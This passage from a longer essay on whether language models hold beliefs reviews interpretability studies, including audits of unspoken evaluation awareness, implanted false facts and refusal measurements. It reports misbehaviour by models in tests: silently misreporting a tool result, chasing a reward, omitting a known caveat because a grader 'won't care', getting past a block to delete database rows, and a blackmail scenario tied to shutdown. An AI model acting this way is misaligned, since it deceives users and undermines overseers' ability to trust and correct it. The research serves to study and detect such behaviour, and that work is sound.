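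Other readouts are closer to a judgment. In the example most like the lithium case, a user writes that they have taken Tylenol (paracetamol) and their pain is gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before the model had finished reading the message. When it was 1,000 mg, a normal dose, the lens showed "safe" and "safely". Both messages had the same topic, so the model must have been responding to the dose. In a version of the model without assistant training, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

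This is better evidence than a probe that might be detecting only two drug names, but it doesn't show that the model endorses the claim that this dose is dangerous. The words could also reflect a plan to check whether it is. The example is also only a readout, so it doesn't show how "dangerous" would affect the model's reply.

Another experiment does show an active state working as a decision. In the prompt, the model had made a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and the last result had made it either happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the state for the appropriate one was strongly active, and swapping the two states reversed the choice. The active state therefore does more than repeat the prompt, although a decision to switch is a plan and not a belief.

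The researchers came closest to seeing the model reject a proposition when they started its reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city. Words such as "false" and "although" became active in the J-space, and the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. When the question was about values and they made the model choose an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" became active, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. So a sign of disagreement in the J-space is not enough to predict whether the model will act on it.

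For the lithium case, a researcher could repeat the medication-plan test with "dangerous" exchanged for "safe". They could also test a conversation in which a character in the user's novel takes lithium with ibuprofen, but the user takes neither lithium nor anything else that interacts with ibuprofen. "Dangerous" might well become active, but the user's own schedule should stay the same. If the schedule changed, the state would be acting as a general alarm rather than a judgment about this user.

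### Danger words just before the answer

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to measure how well six small open models recognise dangerous requests. They gave each model 313 requests it should refuse and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a computer process. At the last token before the reply, they took the 100 highest-scoring words at each layer and counted how many were on a fixed list of 170 words about risk, illegality and refusal.

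Their *SafetyAUC* is the AUROC of this count. A separate model graded the answers to the dangerous requests, and a text search counted refusals.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Answers graded harmful | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
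| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0% |

Prosvirnin and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can fail. The first is to barely separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, as the version of Qwen3 4B in the last row does. The second is to separate them well but still give many answers that the grader classifies as harmful, as Qwen3 1.7B and the version with extra safety training do. The second failure would closely parallel the lithium case, since the model would recognise the danger but its answer would not change.

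The evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. The version with extra safety training usually begins by saying the request is illegal and then offers an alternative. The text search doesn't count this as a refusal, and the grader may mistake it for harmful help. The figures for Qwen3 1.7B are totals, so its harmful answers may have come mainly from the requests it recognised least well.

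The word list also doesn't separate recognising a danger from preparing to refuse. The count covers all the layers, including the last few, where the lens mostly shows what the model is about to say. A model about to write "illegal" would score well for that reason alone. Removing the refusal direction could therefore have lowered the score even if the model still recognised the danger. Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is correlational and misses dangers that a model represents in words outside the list.

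The lithium case is easier to interpret in one respect, because the reply contains no warning that the lens could be picking up early. If danger words ranked high just before the ibuprofen schedule, they would probably reflect something other than the coming text. The harmless requests suggest a good control, in which the user doesn't mention lithium but writes that their ankle is killing them. Danger words should rank low there if they track the risk rather than the tone.

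Even a clear result would not show what the model takes the danger to be. Most requests in *Silent Alarm* are dangerous because of what the user might do with the answer, whereas in the lithium case the user is the one at risk. The score would count "illegal" and "toxic" equally, although they suggest very different judgments.

### An implanted state that goes unreported

A model can also deny a state that affects what it does. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction that other researchers had extracted by comparing activations for descriptions of pain with those for fear, sadness and other controls. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of three open models from 2024 while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer, then asked them in a new message whether anything had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character,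 or nothing.

The added direction changes the answer, so a model could infer from its own text that something was wrong. Ferrara therefore asked the same question about the same altered text without adding the direction. Only a difference between the two reports could show that the model was using the internal state itself.

For pain, sadness and fear in the two smaller models, the state helped in only two trials, one in each of two of the 108 conditions. The largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, never named the pain in 2,880 trials. At the strength used in the original research, keeping the direction on while the models answered made little difference, and they named pain at most 1.9% of the time.

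Yet a probe at the point where the report begins could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The state also affected the model's choices. Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deletes a user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. Without steering, it never deleted the photographs. With the pain direction, it did so in 80 to 83% of trials, compared with 16 to 29% for sadness.

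After training on 80 tasks in which the text gave no clue to the state, the models could also report it correctly on all 40 new tasks. But the training may have created this ability instead of revealing one that already existed. When Ferrara trained Qwen2.5 7B on some states and tested it on others, the model called sadness "pain" in every trial under the same wording of the question.

"Pain" may not be the best name for the direction. When Llama 3.1 8B completed "I feel:" with the direction switched on, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but never a word for physical pain. The lack of a fitting option could explain why models didn't choose "pain", but not why they so often said that nothing had changed. Qwen2.5 32B said this in every report when the direction was switched on at the original strength.

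These results may differ from Claude's reports of "lightning" because Gurnee and colleagues added a direction they had chosen for its connection to speech. The pain direction may lie mostly outside the J-space. Ferrara's experiments don't include the Jacobian lens, which could test this. The models also differ in size and training, and a state that a researcher imposes may work differently from one that a model produces in response to a message.

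This shows how little a model's account of its own state can reveal, though it isn't a case of an unreported belief, because pain has no content that could be true or false. If the lithium user asks, "Did you notice any risk when you wrote that?" and the model says no, the danger could still have been readable in its activations and affected the schedule.

Ferrara also had an unaltered model read the steered answers as if someone else had written them. When the steering was strong, the unaltered model recognised pain in 15 to 79% of the answers, depending on which model had written them. A researcher could do the same with the ibuprofen schedule by giving a pharmacist that schedule and one written for a user on a harmless medicine, and asking which looks more cautious.

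## Audits of production models: suspicions they did not state

Ferrara put the unreported pain state into the models, whereas Anthropic has looked for unreported states that arise on their own in models it was preparing to release. The one it has documented best is a suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, also uses the verb "believe" for Opus 4.6 and for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Developers have a practical reason to look for this suspicion, since a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may treat real users differently.

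### Turning an activation into words and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

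error = average of ‖**a** − R(V(**a**))‖²

Here V(**a**) is the verbalizer's description of activation **a**, and R turns a description back into an activation. The researchers convert the error into a score, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Like the Jacobian lens, the method needs no labelled examples, but it produces sentences instead of a bag of words. A description could therefore distinguish "this is dangerous" from "the user asks whether this is dangerous".

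But the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer wrote garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Because the verbalizer starts from one model's guesses about another, it may keep guessing.

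Some of the descriptions contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The verbalizer was right about general themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, these findings all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and don't show how often the verbalizer is right about what the model suspects.

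The verbalizer might also make inferences of its own, which is a problem for attributing beliefs to the model being audited. Suppose that in the lithium case the activation at "ibuprofen" encodes only the names of the two drugs. The verbalizer has the same pharmacology in its weights as the model it came from, so it could infer the interaction from the names and write "dangerous combination". The belief would then have formed in the verbalizer rather than in the audited model.

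One of the paper's experiments used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study. A verbalizer built from that version sometimes named the study, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method brought out the model's knowledge. But the verbalizer had the same knowledge, so the name could have come from either the model or the verbalizer.

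### The rigged calculator

In one test of Opus 4.6 before its release, the user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user, but told it to report results accurately. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

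The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later returned to that result. The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's output.

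References to deception and to an incorrect result appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. The order of computation supports this interpretation, because a model computes the activations at a token after choosing that token. The activations at "491" therefore can't have helped to select "491". They could only have affected later tokens, where the model might have added that the tool gave a different figure.

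Two methods indicate that the model had computed that the answer is 491 and used this in its reply, which makes a good case for an explicit belief. The evidence that it believed its report conflicts with the tool is much weaker, consisting of a description at one token with no known effect. The case for "I am deceiving the user" is weaker still. Anyone who saw a tool return 492 and a model report 491 might think of deception, and the verbalizer may have described deception for the same reason.

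### A reward for even numbers

The second case, unlike the first, includes an intervention. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with and without a line of code in the system prompt that gave a reward for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The model always gave an odd number without the line, but with it nearly always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

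The descriptions indicated that the model had registered the reward, suspected a test and was weighing both kinds of answer. The researchers took the description at the last character of the code and changed "reward" to "penalty". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and subtracted one from the other:

**d** = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They averaged this direction over five descriptions and added it to the model's activations at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random direction had less effect, and the model's answers were still always numbers.

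We would expect this result if the edit had changed a belief, because a model that seeks the reward should avoid even numbers once it represents them as penalised. The researchers got the result without adding anything about odd numbers to the description, and they regard it as evidence of a "latent belief" that comes before the choice.

Another possible explanation is that a general sense of threat made the model more likely to obey the user, who had asked for an odd number. Repeating the experiment with a user who asks for any number would help to separate the two explanations, because only a model that believed even numbers carried a penalty would still have a reason to avoid them. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and it doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

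### Counting unspoken suspicions

In an Anthropic safety test, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention a test in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present. But one description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this was, they sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. A separate model judged whether each description indicated that the model was aware of being evaluated. If it flagged any of the 50, they counted the transcript as a case of evaluation awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the separate model 97% of the time.

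This rule classed more than 5% of transcripts as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion. For comparison, the rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the paper, gives the rate as 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let them be used in training.

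The counting rule has a large effect on these figures. If each description has probability *p* of a flag, independently of the others, the chance that a transcript counts as aware is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^50

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts, and flagging 0.6% of descriptions is enough to produce the 26% for SWE-bench. So "26% aware" doesn't mean the model spent a quarter of its time suspecting a test. The comparison group is also small. Its result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% doesn't clearly stand out from ordinary use.

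The rule can also miss suspicions. If 1% of the tokens in a long response reflect a suspicion, a sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. On the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the verbalizer detected it. Sampling can't fully explain this, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it.

### Recognising a test format and suspecting a test

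Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the model's true belief is unobservable, so they changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether their measure changed accordingly.

The measure was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. On all six evaluations the researchers tried, it rose when they steered the model towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For example, one multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

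These checks show that the measure responds to something connected with tests, but that something could be the style of the question. The descriptions that counted as aware include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A tutor can recognise an exam-style question without believing that she is sitting the exam. Ordinary conversations contain fewer such questions, and the rewriting removed the style along with the other signs of a test. The steering result shows that the verbalizer can detect a test-related state that researchers have added, but it doesn't show that the model had the suspicion on its own.

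One way to separate recognising the question's style from being suspicious would be to tell the model, believably, that a student had pasted in the question while revising. The model should still recognise the style but become less suspicious.

For a representationalist, the admission that the model's beliefs are unobservable describes an ordinary scientific problem, since we also infer people's beliefs from their effects. A dispositionalist thinks there is no hidden fact behind the model's dispositions, so the remedy is to test more of them. The researchers claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion. They warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

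They also explain why they didn't ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The question might lead it to combine clues for the first time. In Audi's terms, the model would then have been disposed to form the belief during the test, but wouldn't yet have had it. They think the verbalizer is less likely to combine clues because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. That reduces the problem, but one activation can still contain enough clues for an inference.

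### Figures from later audits

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes about a new model. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation, then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. They found awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%.

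The share is much larger if we count conversations instead of turns. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations (71.3% showed none), which matches the figure of about 29% in *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card.

| Model | Material | Unit | Share with awareness in the readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | Transcript, 50 tokens | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | Transcript, 50 tokens | 4% |
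| Opus 4.6 | claude.ai | Transcript, 50 tokens | Under 1% |
| Mythos Preview | Simulated conversations | Turn | 7.6%, including some voiced |
| Mythos Preview | Simulated conversations | Conversation | 28.7%, unspoken only |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Code | Turn | 0.3% |

These rates don't show whether Mythos Preview was more suspicious than Opus 4.6, because the material and the counting rules both differ.

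For Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic compared the verbalizer with probes and with the model's answers when asked in a follow-up how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three methods gave higher scores to more suspicious-looking scenarios, but they agreed only weakly on individual transcripts. The probes scored test conversations built from real Claude Code sessions much like ordinary use, while the verbalizer and the follow-up answers rated them as markedly more test-like. Either the methods measure different aspects of test awareness or some are unreliable.

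The same card has better causal evidence about a related state, awareness of a grader during training. When the researchers suppressed directions for this state in an earlier version of the model, it flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and received less reward. The content of its programming solutions seemed to change much less.

Some readouts are false. When Mythos 5 abandoned a literature search after one step, the descriptions mentioned a token budget about to run out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a model that worked around a block to delete rows from a database. Just before it acted, the descriptions suggested that the user had approved the deletion, but the user had not.

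A description that conflicts with the conversation might reflect a false belief held by the model, which could interest philosophers, or the verbalizer might have invented it. Checking the description against the conversation can't tell us which. If researchers discard every such description, they will also discard those that reflect the model's false beliefs. A better test would be to edit "approved" to "not approved" and see whether the model stops to ask.

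Agreement between the tools is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the verbalizer is a modified copy of the model under study, and other Claude models grade its descriptions and search them for patterns. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of another card from this series, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

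### Did the models believe it?

For a representationalist, the reward case comes closest to belief. The description gives a definite content, that even numbers earn a reward, and changing it altered the model's choice in a way that made sense. That supports saying the model believed this, but only for one fragile toy prompt and only if the obedience explanation is wrong. The evidence for unspoken suspicions of being tested is weaker. Steering against test-related directions made Mythos Preview somewhat more willing to help with misuse, so such states probably affect behavior. But the researchers built those directions from contrasting prompts, and a probe they built in a similar way agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. We therefore can't assume that the states the verbalizer described were the ones that affected behavior.

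A dispositionalist shouldn't read much into a model not saying that it suspects a test. A student doesn't write "this is an exam" on the answer sheet, and few of these tasks gave the model any reason to comment on its situation. It matters more whether the model would say so if asked, and whether it treated the stakes as unreal. Mythos 5's follow-up answers matched the readouts only loosely, which suggests an in-between case of belief at best. An interpretationist would note that Mythos Preview scored about as well on alignment in the scenarios with the most unspoken awareness as in the others, so attributing the suspicion to it hardly helps us predict its behavior in those scenarios.

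"Believed" is therefore too strong for most of the transcripts the measure flags. Anthropic words it better in the June card, cautioning that the readouts alone show a model "internally associating its situation with the verbalized concepts" but don't establish that it is reasoning about those concepts or acting on them.

### From suspected tests to endangered users

The low rates in ordinary use suggest that models seldom suspect a test when they are talking to real users, but the rates do not measure how often models notice a danger to a user and fail to mention it.

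The later cards come closer to that question. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 groups some findings under the title "Suppressing a material caveat". In these cases, the model apparently thinks that a caveat matters but leaves it out of its response. That would describe the lithium case well, but the card doesn't report how often this happens. The transcripts also came mostly from an early version of the model, and other monitoring had already flagged them as concerning.

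In one example, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that it would count one receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The verbalizer's descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care". The final answer gave the inflated total without the note. The written reasoning is enough to show that the model had noticed the problem, but the verbalizer's description suggests why it may have left out the note.

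An earlier fault in Opus 4.6 is a better precedent for an unspoken assumption about a user. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions kept referring to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and well before the model replied in Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the likely cause in training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The model may have assumed the user was Russian, or may only have been preparing to write in Russian.

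Suspecting a test can also make it harder to tell what a model believes about a user. In one simulated conversation, a bank customer gave subtle signs of suicidal thoughts. In its reasoning, Mythos Preview discussed the customer's possible distress, and it gently offered crisis-line resources in its reply, but the descriptions called the exchange a safety test. If the model believed it was in a test, it's unclear whether it also believed that a person was in danger. It may have been acting on the supposition that someone was, as an actor does. Conversely, a model that doesn't warn a lithium user during a test may have recognised the danger but assumed that nobody would take the pills, which would be an excusing condition for its silence.

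One steering result suggests that omissions could be more common outside tests. When researchers suppressed a direction linked to behaving differently under observation, Mythos 5 more often identified a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may affect whether the model acts on concerns more than whether it notices them. If so, a model that warns lithium users in a safety test might notice the same danger in an ordinary conversation and not mention it. This is speculative, because the pattern comes from the transcripts with the largest effects, and some unrelated control directions also increased misbehaviour.

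For the lithium case, a researcher could combine the medication-plan test with the reward experiment's method by changing "dangerous" to "safe" in the descriptions. If the plan then included regular ibuprofen after previously leaving it out, that would be some evidence that the verbalizer had not inferred the danger itself, particularly if the same edit made no difference in a conversation about two harmless medicines.

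## How the same model behaves under different prompts

Most of the tests suggested for the lithium case compare a model's replies to several requests, and those replies may conflict. Suppose the model warns a user who asks, "Is ibuprofen safe with my medicines?" but doesn't mention lithium when the user asks for a schedule. Suppose also that a fitness app instructs the model to play a coach who thinks pharmacists fuss too much, and in that role it tells a lithium user that ibuprofen never hurt anybody.

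A representationalist can look for a single stored content behind all of these replies, but a dispositionalist can only compare them with a believer's dispositional profile. Although the pharmacology and the user's medicines are the same in every conversation, the model fits that profile well when the user asks directly, less well when the user asks for a schedule, and hardly at all when the model plays the coach.

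### One believer, several believers or an in-between case

We could treat the prompts as different circumstances in which the model shows the same set of dispositions. The model might believe in the danger throughout but say so only when the request calls for it, and the instruction to play the coach would excuse its denial. If so, the model should act on the belief whenever that excuse no longer applies. For example, if the user says their hands have started to shake, we would expect the model to drop the role and ask about lithium.

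Or each prompt might create a different believer. The assistant would then believe that ibuprofen is dangerous for this user and the coach wouldn't, much as two people who went to the same school can disagree. If so, the coach's other answers should fit its denial, so it would put ibuprofen in the weekly plan and blame the shaking on too much coffee.

The model could also be an in-between case. We would then expect mixed behavior even within one conversation. For example, when playing a coach, the model might scoff at the risk but leave ibuprofen out of the plan.

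In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) call this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. One is that every session produces a new agent, so a model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next is in effect two agents. But that example involves different goals, and a person can take up chess without changing their beliefs, so it is harder to explain why two sessions would disagree about lithium.

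The reply also risks being too easy. If every change of wording created a new believer, no model could be inconsistent, and we could infer nothing from its beliefs in one conversation about its beliefs in the next.

Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the varied outputs. The model may then say things it doesn't believe, and they describe the instability as evidence of lying. Such a goal would explain both a short schedule and a coach who stays in character. If this reply is right, something inside the model should still represent the combination as dangerous while the coach denies it, and researchers can check whether it does.

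### What has the dispositions

Choosing between these readings depends partly on what we are attributing the belief to. Chalmers takes up that question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the four candidates he considers:

- the *model*, meaning the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define;
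- a *hardware instance*, a particular machine running the model;
- a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the work;
- a *thread*, a chain of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before, even if the company switches models partway through.

Chalmers rejects the model as the thing a user talks to because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit. He also rejects the hardware, because one server may handle many people's conversations at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in different states. He prefers the thread to the virtual instance because the user still seems to be talking to the same thing when the model changes mid-conversation.

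Chalmers also avoids claiming that threads have beliefs in the full sense, and speaks instead of *quasi-beliefs*. A system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some.

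If the weights have the dispositions, all three lithium conversations are evidence about one believer. If threads have them, the coach's denial is little evidence about the conversation in which the user asked for a schedule. A thread can still have dispositions it doesn't show. A researcher can test for them by copying the schedule conversation after the model's reply and sending each copy a different next message, such as a question about safety, a request for a weekly plan or a mention of a tremor. The answers show what that conversation was disposed to do. Nobody can test a person this way, because answering one question changes the person's state before the next.

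Congdon objects that asking a model to play a villain can instantly invert its quasi-beliefs. Congdon thinks that if one prompt can do this, we are describing a highly context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. Chalmers responds to worries about instability by arguing that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model lacks them on topics where it is too erratic. Congdon also moves quickly from what a model says in a role to what it quasi-believes, since an actor's lines can change with the part without any change in the actor's beliefs.

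Beckmann and Butlin propose the character as a further candidate. They define a "persona" as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is the clearest example. A persona could be a separate mind in each conversation or a single mind across all the conversations in which it appears.

Their own small experiment suggests that the character a model adopts in a conversation is carried in its activations. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious and, without changing the text, altered the saved activations for its earlier replies by about 15% in the direction of the ordinary assistant. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a ghost in the machine with the original activations and a language model with the altered ones.

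If minds are tied to characters within a conversation, a new character has full access to what came before, which they consider a drawback of the view. If the fitness app switched the coach on halfway through, the coach could draw on the message about lithium and on any danger pattern the model had already computed.

The coach may be too shallow to count as a persona. Beckmann and Butlin report work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while the models' internal representations of truth changed little. Narrow training that makes a model broadly malicious changed those representations much more. This supports the view that an assistant playing the coach still represents ibuprofen as dangerous.

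In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed finished conversations to a Gemma model as if they had just taken place. In one, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. At various points, the researchers measured how far the activations separated true answers from false ones. The separation hardly changed for general questions, but it reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that false answers looked true by this measure.

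Gemma hadn't written those conversations, and going along with a long exchange may differ from playing a part on request. But the result means a probe fitted on ordinary conversations could classify ibuprofen as safe while the coach is speaking. The model might be treating ibuprofen as safe in that conversation, or the probe might be measuring what fits the conversation instead of what is true. Asking the model in the same chat to write a factual note to the user's doctor would help tell these possibilities apart.

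### Three warning rates and several verdicts

Even someone who has settled on the weights as the believer has to decide how much each prompt should count. Suppose a researcher runs each version of the lithium conversation a thousand times. The model warns the user in 95% of runs when they ask directly, 45% when they ask for a schedule, and 5% when it plays the coach. (These numbers are invented.) If *r* is the warning rate under a prompt and *w* is the weight we give that prompt, with the weights adding up to 1, then:

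overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃

| What counts most | Direct question | Schedule | Coach | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 48% |
| Answers to direct questions | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 83% |
| Unprompted warnings | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Both assistant prompts, with the coach excused | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 70% |
| Role play | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 22% |

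A pharmacist who plans to ask the model direct questions could reasonably say that it believes there is a danger, but the company behind the fitness app would be unwise to say so. Schwitzgebel accepts that such verdicts depend on what the speaker needs to know. But "the model believes it" is then short for a claim about particular uses, and a listener who doesn't know how the speaker weighs those uses could easily be misled.

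The overall rate also doesn't show how the model's warnings depend on the prompt. A model that warned 48% of the time under every prompt would have the same equally weighted average, but we could never tell in advance when it would warn, whereas the model in the example is quite predictable once we know the prompt. The rate also treats silence and denial alike, although telling a lithium user that ibuprofen is harmless is much harder to reconcile with believing it is dangerous than leaving out the warning is.

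Different patterns of results could produce the 45%. Suppose the researcher writes 100 versions of the schedule request and runs each one 100 times. Every version might produce a warning in about 45 of its runs, because the software picks each token partly at random. Or 45 versions might always produce a warning and the other 55 never produce one. In that second case, the model would have firm dispositions that depend on the wording, and the researcher could look for what the 45 versions have in common, perhaps that the user names lithium again.

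Warning rates should also be compared with those in harmless cases. Suppose the researcher replaces lithium with a medicine that is safe to take with ibuprofen, and the model still warns in 90% of direct questions, 5% of schedule requests and 1% of conversations with the coach. Lithium then raises the rate by 5 points for direct questions, 40 for schedules and 4 for the coach. Most of the warnings in response to direct questions were therefore routine caution. The schedule requests are much better evidence that the model recognised the danger, although they produced less than half as many warnings.

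### Facts that models hold in one setting and reject in another

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of variation in *Believe It or Not* by planting false facts in models and testing the models in many settings. The 24 facts ranged from the believable (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B with one fact planted at a time.

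They planted each fact in three ways: by writing a persuasive system prompt, by editing the weights directly, and by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They then set tasks in which the fact mattered but the question didn't mention it. For example, to test whether a model had absorbed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

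Models given the false facts through the system prompt or document training used most of them in such tasks, though they used the absurd ones less. Direct editing worked poorly. Prompting and document training differed when the researchers put the model under pressure. They told it that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, or had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference.

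The gravity example most resembles the conflicting lithium replies. The trained model used the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. If we saw only one of these responses, we would predict the other wrongly. A dispositionalist would call this an in-between case, like Ellen's rule about Spanish nouns.

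Such cases may be more common than the study's percentages suggest. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. That makes sense for comparing ways of planting a fact, but it discards some of the answers most likely to indicate an in-between belief.

The pressure tests also measure how models respond to evidence. "You were just finetuned on something false" is evidence, and a reasonable person who heard it from a trusted source would become less confident. A model that believed the facts but responds to criticism could therefore back down, as could one that was only playing along. This weakens Slocum and colleagues' reading of the prompted models' collapse as a sign that they had never really believed the facts.

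The researchers' first probe, trained on ordinary true and false answers, usually classed the planted claims as true and the original facts as false, after both prompting and document training. By this measure, a system prompt can change what a model represents as true without making the model defend the claim. A stricter probe, trained to tell planted falsehoods from true statements, could pick out most of the planted ones but failed on the most plausible claims from document training. The researchers note that a difference in representation need not mean the model disbelieves the planted claims, because invented documents also differ from ordinary text in style.

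### The same patient with a different answer format

Much smaller changes than a new role can affect a model's answers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six models 60 short medical cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. When patients described their symptoms in everyday language, the models were right 84.4% of the time when they had to answer with a single letter and 78.7% when they could write freely. With the original, more structured description and its usual format, they were right 81.8% of the time.

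According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the letter and free-text versions contain the same clinical text and differ only in an added block of 50 to 60 tokens of multiple-choice instructions. No medical fact can therefore explain the difference in the model's behavior.

Correctness changed with the format more often than the average difference of under six points suggests. Each model answered each case once with a letter and once in free text, which gives 720 pairs of answers. In 68 pairs only the letter was right, and in 22 only the free text was, so correctness differed in about one pair in eight. Some of those differences would have occurred even if the researchers had run the same prompt twice. Two judges also had to interpret the free-text answers, which adds some error that a single letter avoids. Four of the six models scored 4 to 13 points higher with letters, while the two Gemini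 models scored about the same either way.

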